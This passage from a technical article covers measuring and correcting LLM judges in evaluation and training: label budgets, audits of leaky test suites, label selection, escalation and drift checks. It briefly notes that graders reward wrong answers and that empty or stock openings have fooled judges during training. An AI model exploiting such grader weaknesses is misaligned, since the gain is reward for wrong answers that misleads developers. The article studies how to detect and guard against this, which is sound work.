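Here p is the pass rate on n answers, A is the corrected accuracy, r and s are the judge's true positive and true negative rates, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of right and wrong answers used to measure those rates. For the lenient judge, with n = 1,000 and m₁ = m₀ = 100, the interval is 60% plus or minus 22 points. In simulations with a better judge, intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

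A developer can also use the formula to calculate how many labels they need. The table assumes a true accuracy of 60%, equal numbers of right and wrong answers among those labelled, and enough graded answers to make the first term negligible.

| Grader | True positive rate | True negative rate | J | Labels for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 3,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same task | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.37 | 1,960 |
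| Judge in the simulations | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 560 |
| A very good grader | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 90 |
| People only, no grader | – | – | – | 370 |

With the first three graders, it would be cheaper to skip the grader and have people mark 370 answers. Lee and colleagues derive that a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be correct more than about 85% of the time before the correction can beat human labels alone. This threshold is higher when the model's accuracy is far from 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses, met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark.

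Their paper also mentions a case where about 200 labels give an interval less than 0.1 wide. That case is unusually favourable because the corrected accuracy is exactly zero, so the half of the interval below zero drops out. At an accuracy of 50%, the same judge would need about 640 labels.

They also suggest how to divide labels between right and wrong answers after a pilot with about ten of each. Their shortcut assumes a nearly perfect judge. For the lenient judge, it assigns 38% of the labels to wrong answers, while the full formula assigns 60%. The developer would do better with an even split than with the shortcut.

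The developer also needs the rates for each type of question. In the earlier example, the judge had a J of −0.4 on a tenth of the questions and 0.21 on the rest. Labeling twenty right and twenty wrong answers from that tenth would usually reveal the problem, since the standard error of J would be about 0.14. But each type needs its own forty labels, and the developer has to guess which types matter. Lee and colleagues recommend grouping responses, for example by length, correcting each group separately, and then averaging. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a stratified version of a related method for the same reason.

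The correction works even when J is −0.4. The judge passes 56% of answers in the bad class, and (0.56 − 0.8)/(−0.4) again gives 60%. A developer can therefore measure a model with such a judge, but training on its raw verdicts would push the model towards wrong answers.

### Auditing the questions before training

Average rates don't identify the individual questions on which a grader will reward mistakes. To find those questions, a developer can sample answers from the untrained model, grade them, and apply a stricter check to the ones that pass.

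Before the leaky-suite experiment, Zhang audited 16 programs per task from the starting model, counting those that passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. Tasks with more of these programs in the audit also tended to have more of them rewarded during training (rank correlation 0.80, or 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty). Among rewarded programs, the share that failed the larger suite was 43.8 percentage points higher on tasks the audit had flagged than on clean ones.

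Auditing 250 tasks requires 4,000 programs and no human labels. The audit is likely to find tasks that accept wrong solutions. Zhang cites another audit, of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

An audit of sixteen samples can miss rare mistakes. If the model makes a particular mistake in 5% of its answers, the audit has a 56% chance of including it at least once. At 1%, the chance is 15%. Training can make a rare answer common, although Egashira and colleagues found that most of the triggers that did lasting damage were common from the start. A developer who uses a judge can also test it on inputs such as empty answers and stock openings, both of which have fooled judges during training.

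The audit shows where a grader will reward wrong answers, but it can't predict how much this will harm the model. Zhang's flagged tasks received a lot of undeserved reward, yet average accuracy on new tasks did not measurably fall. The results are most worrying when the same habit earns reward on many questions, so the developer should read the false passes as well as count them.

Many tasks have no larger test suite, so people have to check the answers that pass. The judge itself is unlikely to do this job well. In an exploratory test by Zhang, two frontier judges were only weakly able to recognise their own false passes.

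### Choosing which labels to buy

Some developers train a model on its own majority votes because they can't afford to buy an answer for every problem. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ask which answers such a developer should buy. Accuracy collapsed when they trained a model on its majority votes, but not when they removed the problems with wrong votes, so the wrong votes were the main cause of the collapse.

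Some wrong majority votes do more harm than others. Wang and colleagues measure the harm by computing GRPO's advantages twice, once from the vote and once from the true answer, and taking the distance between the two lists. Suppose five of eight responses give answer A, two give B and one gives C. If A is right, the lists are the same and the distance is zero, so buying the true label would change nothing. If B is right, training on the vote penalizes the two correct responses and rewards five wrong ones, and the distance is 5.3. If none of the responses is right, the distance is 2.8. Labels are therefore most worth buying for problems that the model sometimes solves but where the majority answer is wrong. A true label then gives the model a correct response to learn from, while a label for a problem it never solves can only cancel the reward for a wrong answer.

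The developer can't compute this distance before buying the label, so the method, CARE, predicts it with two small classifiers. They use information that training already produces, such as the vote split, response lengths and the model's internal activations. The first estimates the chance that the vote is right. CARE keeps the most reliable votes as labels, giving less weight to those with a lower estimated chance of being right. Among the remaining problems, it buys answers for those with the largest predicted distance and drops the rest. Each purchased answer also becomes training data for the classifiers.

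The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests when the method could obtain answers to 20% of the problems, or 3,400 answers for a set of 17,000 problems.

| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% bought at random, votes for the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% with the most divided votes, votes for the rest | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
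| 20% with the largest true distance, votes for the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All labels true | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling a random 20% of problems barely helped, because wrong votes on the other 80% still misled the model. CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between training on votes and training on true labels. On the smallest model, it matched full labelling with only 40% of the answers labelled.

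Much of CARE's advantage probably comes from discarding votes rather than from choosing labels well. It beat a method that kept every remaining vote, even though that method selected problems by their true distance, which no real developer could do. The simpler methods also improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the purchased answers. On the 4B model, CARE worked best when it kept votes for a quarter of the problems and ignored more than half of the training set. A developer with a small budget could therefore start by training on the purchased answers alone.

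The experiments measured accuracy, not calibration. Their target was also the best checkpoint of each run, which a developer can identify only with trusted labels.

### Sending doubtful verdicts to people

Buying labels where the votes are most divided barely helped, and *selective escalation*, a popular way of using human reviewers, has the same weakness. The pipeline accepts a grader's confident verdicts automatically and sends the others to people, so nobody reviews the grader's confident mistakes. Tian and colleagues present selective escalation as a main reason to want calibrated judges. But they found that judges such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o gave most of their verdicts 90% to 100% confidence, and that their accuracy on those verdicts was well below that.

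Suppose a judge model gives 1,000 verdicts. It is at least 90% confident in 800 of them, and 15% of those are wrong. It is less confident in the other 200, and 40% of those are wrong. Sending the 200 to human reviewers corrects 80 mistakes but leaves 120 confident mistakes in the data. The reviewers would see only the less confident verdicts and find many of them wrong, which looks like evidence that the system works.

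The developer can fix this blind spot by also sending people a random sample of the confident verdicts. If they check 100 of the 800, they should find about 15 mistakes, which puts the error rate among confident verdicts at 15% plus or minus 7 points. This corrects few mistakes directly, but it shows that a verdict with 90% confidence is right only about 85% of the time. The developer can then raise the cut-off, switch graders or look for a type of question on which the mistakes cluster. (Where even a sample is too expensive, contradiction checks can find some shared errors without labels.)

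Tian and colleagues also propose a score for deciding whether to accept a judge's most confident verdicts automatically. The score is (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) multiplied by the share of verdicts near the ends of the confidence scale, with accuracy measured only on those verdicts. A judge that is right on half of them scores zero, however many there are, and a perfect judge that is always certain scores about 65 on the paper's scale. The best of the 14 judges, Qwen3-235B, scored 17.5. GPT-4o scored 1.6 and Mistral-Nemo −11.6, so accepting their confident verdicts would save work but let many mistakes through.

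### Checking every round

All of these measurements go out of date as training changes the model, so the developer needs a fixed set of questions with trusted answers, kept out of training. After every round, the developer should use this set to measure the model's mean confidence, accuracy and ECE. The grader's pass rate can't replace this check. For instance, a model trained with a Brier-based reward learns to state confidence that matches the grader's pass rate, even when that rate is far above the model's accuracy.

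Reusing the same questions in each round reduces the noise. Suppose the model's accuracy is 60% on 600 questions and one answer in ten changes between right and wrong from one round to the next. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points for two different sets of 600. This is small enough to detect a drift of five points over several rounds, like the one in the self-training loop. Detecting a one-point change in a single round would take about 4,000 questions.

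If the set has an answer key, the developer can also use it to monitor the grader without collecting more labels. The developer hides the key from the grader, has the grader mark the model's new answers, and compares those marks with the key to compute the grader's true and false positive rates for that round. Essays and advice have no answer key, so people have to label new answers each round.

Old rates can be badly misleading. Suppose the model's accuracy stays at 60% but its wrong answers become more convincing, so the lenient judge passes 85% of them instead of 75%. The pass rate rises from 87.6% to 91.6%. Correcting it with the old rates gives (0.916 − 0.75)/0.21, or 79%, so the developer would see a false improvement of 19 points.

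Lee and colleagues prove that their correction remains valid when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's two rates stay the same. Those rates often change when the judge grades a different model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this with answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
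|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at grading Gemma's answers. Using one set of rates for both models put the less accurate model ahead with high confidence. In Fiedler's simulations, sharing rates could also give a worse result than making no correction. The biology comparison was between two different models, but sharing rates across training rounds of one model could cause the same problem, because training can change a model's answers a great deal.

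Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, the difference, and its confidence interval before trusting a shared correction. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing the correction. In the example with more convincing wrong answers, J falls by 0.10. With 100 right and 100 wrong labelled answers from each round, the interval for the change would be about ±0.12, so the developer could easily miss the fall, even though it creates an illusory gain of 19 points.

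A developer with a weak grader may do better to use those 200 new labels on a random sample of the latest model's answers. The sample gives the model's accuracy to within about seven percentage points without assuming anything about the grader. The model's confidence is easier to keep up to date, because label-free recalibration can adjust its temperature between checks as long as its accuracy hasn't changed much.

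### How many labels can a judge save?

The trusted sample and the judge's verdicts can be combined. Fiedler's simulations favour a method called PPI++, which takes the accuracy on the labelled sample and adds

λ × (pass rate on all answers − pass rate on the labelled sample).

Suppose people find that 62% of 200 labelled answers are right, and the lenient judge passes 89% of those 200 answers but 87.6% of the full set. The sample was probably a little easier than average, so the estimate should come down. The best weight λ for this judge is about 0.46, which lowers the estimate to 61.4%. Unlike the pass-rate correction, this method can give a poor judge very little weight, so it rarely does much worse than human labels alone.

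With unlimited judge verdicts, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the truth. For the lenient judge, ρ² is about 0.10, so its verdicts reduce the number of labels needed by only about a tenth.

According to Zhang's summary, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting the judge's bias can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

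A calculation for yes/no verdicts shows where the half comes from. Let A be the model's accuracy, at least 50%, and let the judge be equally accurate. The most useful judge with that accuracy errs only by failing right answers. Its ρ² is 1 − 1/(2A), so the developer still needs 1/(2A) of the labels. That is 83% when A is 60%, 56% when A is 90%, and close to half only when A approaches 100%.

This limit matters most for the strongest models, because no better judge exists for them. It concerns only the effort needed to measure accuracy, so a judge no better than the model can still help in training if its J is positive. The limit also doesn't apply to a grader that has an answer key or a good test suite, because that grader can be far more accurate than the model.

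### When experts disagree

In some fields, even trusted labels are uncertain. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The benchmark kept only preferences in which the researchers reported strong confidence and the scores differed by at least two points out of five, which left 92 pairs.

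Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would have agreed with the labels 53% of the time at first, and 68% of the time after discussion and the confidence filter. After the filter on score differences, estimated agreement was still only 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, with an interval of roughly ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, even though both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

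Noise in the labels explains only part of the models' low scores. If the labels and a second researcher were equally reliable and made independent mistakes, 77% agreement would mean that each was right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87%, and a model that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time, for a J of 0.27. But experts may make the same mistakes, as models do, in which case their agreement would overstate how often they are right. A developer who corrects a judge with such labels learns how often experts would approve of answers, which may differ from how often the answers are right.

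Measured outcomes can sometimes replace expert opinion. *TasteVal* (2026) scores judgements about experiments by the results the experiments produced, and the best model beat the expert baseline on that test. Running the experiments takes more resources than asking for an opinion, but the resulting labels don't depend on whether experts agree.
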